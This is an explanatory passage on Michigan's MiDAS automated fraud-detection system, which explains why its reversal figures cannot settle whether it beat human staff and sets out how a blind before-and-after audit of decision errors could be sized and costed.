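Michigan's figures don't measure how well people decided before MiDAS. The agency reversed 85% of the computer's findings and 44% of those with staff involved. But the computer had also picked the cases that staff worked on, and staff could apply the same rules, under which an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud. Judges reversed or changed 41% of agency decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers only decisions that somebody appealed.

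The number of findings is more informative. The 26,882 fraud cases in the memo were more than five times the usual annual number, so at the old pace staff would have made fewer than 10,000 findings in 22 months. Even if all of those had been wrong, staff would have falsely accused far fewer people than the roughly 44,000 reversals suggest MiDAS did. But staff may have missed real fraud that MiDAS caught, and a review of fraud findings can't show how much.

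A fair comparison needs a random sample of decisions from before the system arrived and another from after. The same auditors should decide both sets again, by the same standard, without knowing who or what made the original decision. They should check for overpayments as well as wrong denials, and compare claims of the same kind, since a year with many storms brings harder cases. They should also assess the final decisions after human review, because those are what claimants receive.

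Detecting a change in the error rate takes more files than measuring a single rate. If clerks used to get 5% of claims wrong and the hypothetical office now gets 3.1% wrong, it would need about 1,800 files from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 40 minutes each, auditing 3,600 files takes 2,400 hours and costs about $89,000. An office that had audited all along would already have done the earlier half. SNAP has published error rates for years, so a state that adopts AI can compare its results with its own past and with states that haven't adopted it. Most insurers would first have to check whether they still have the old files.
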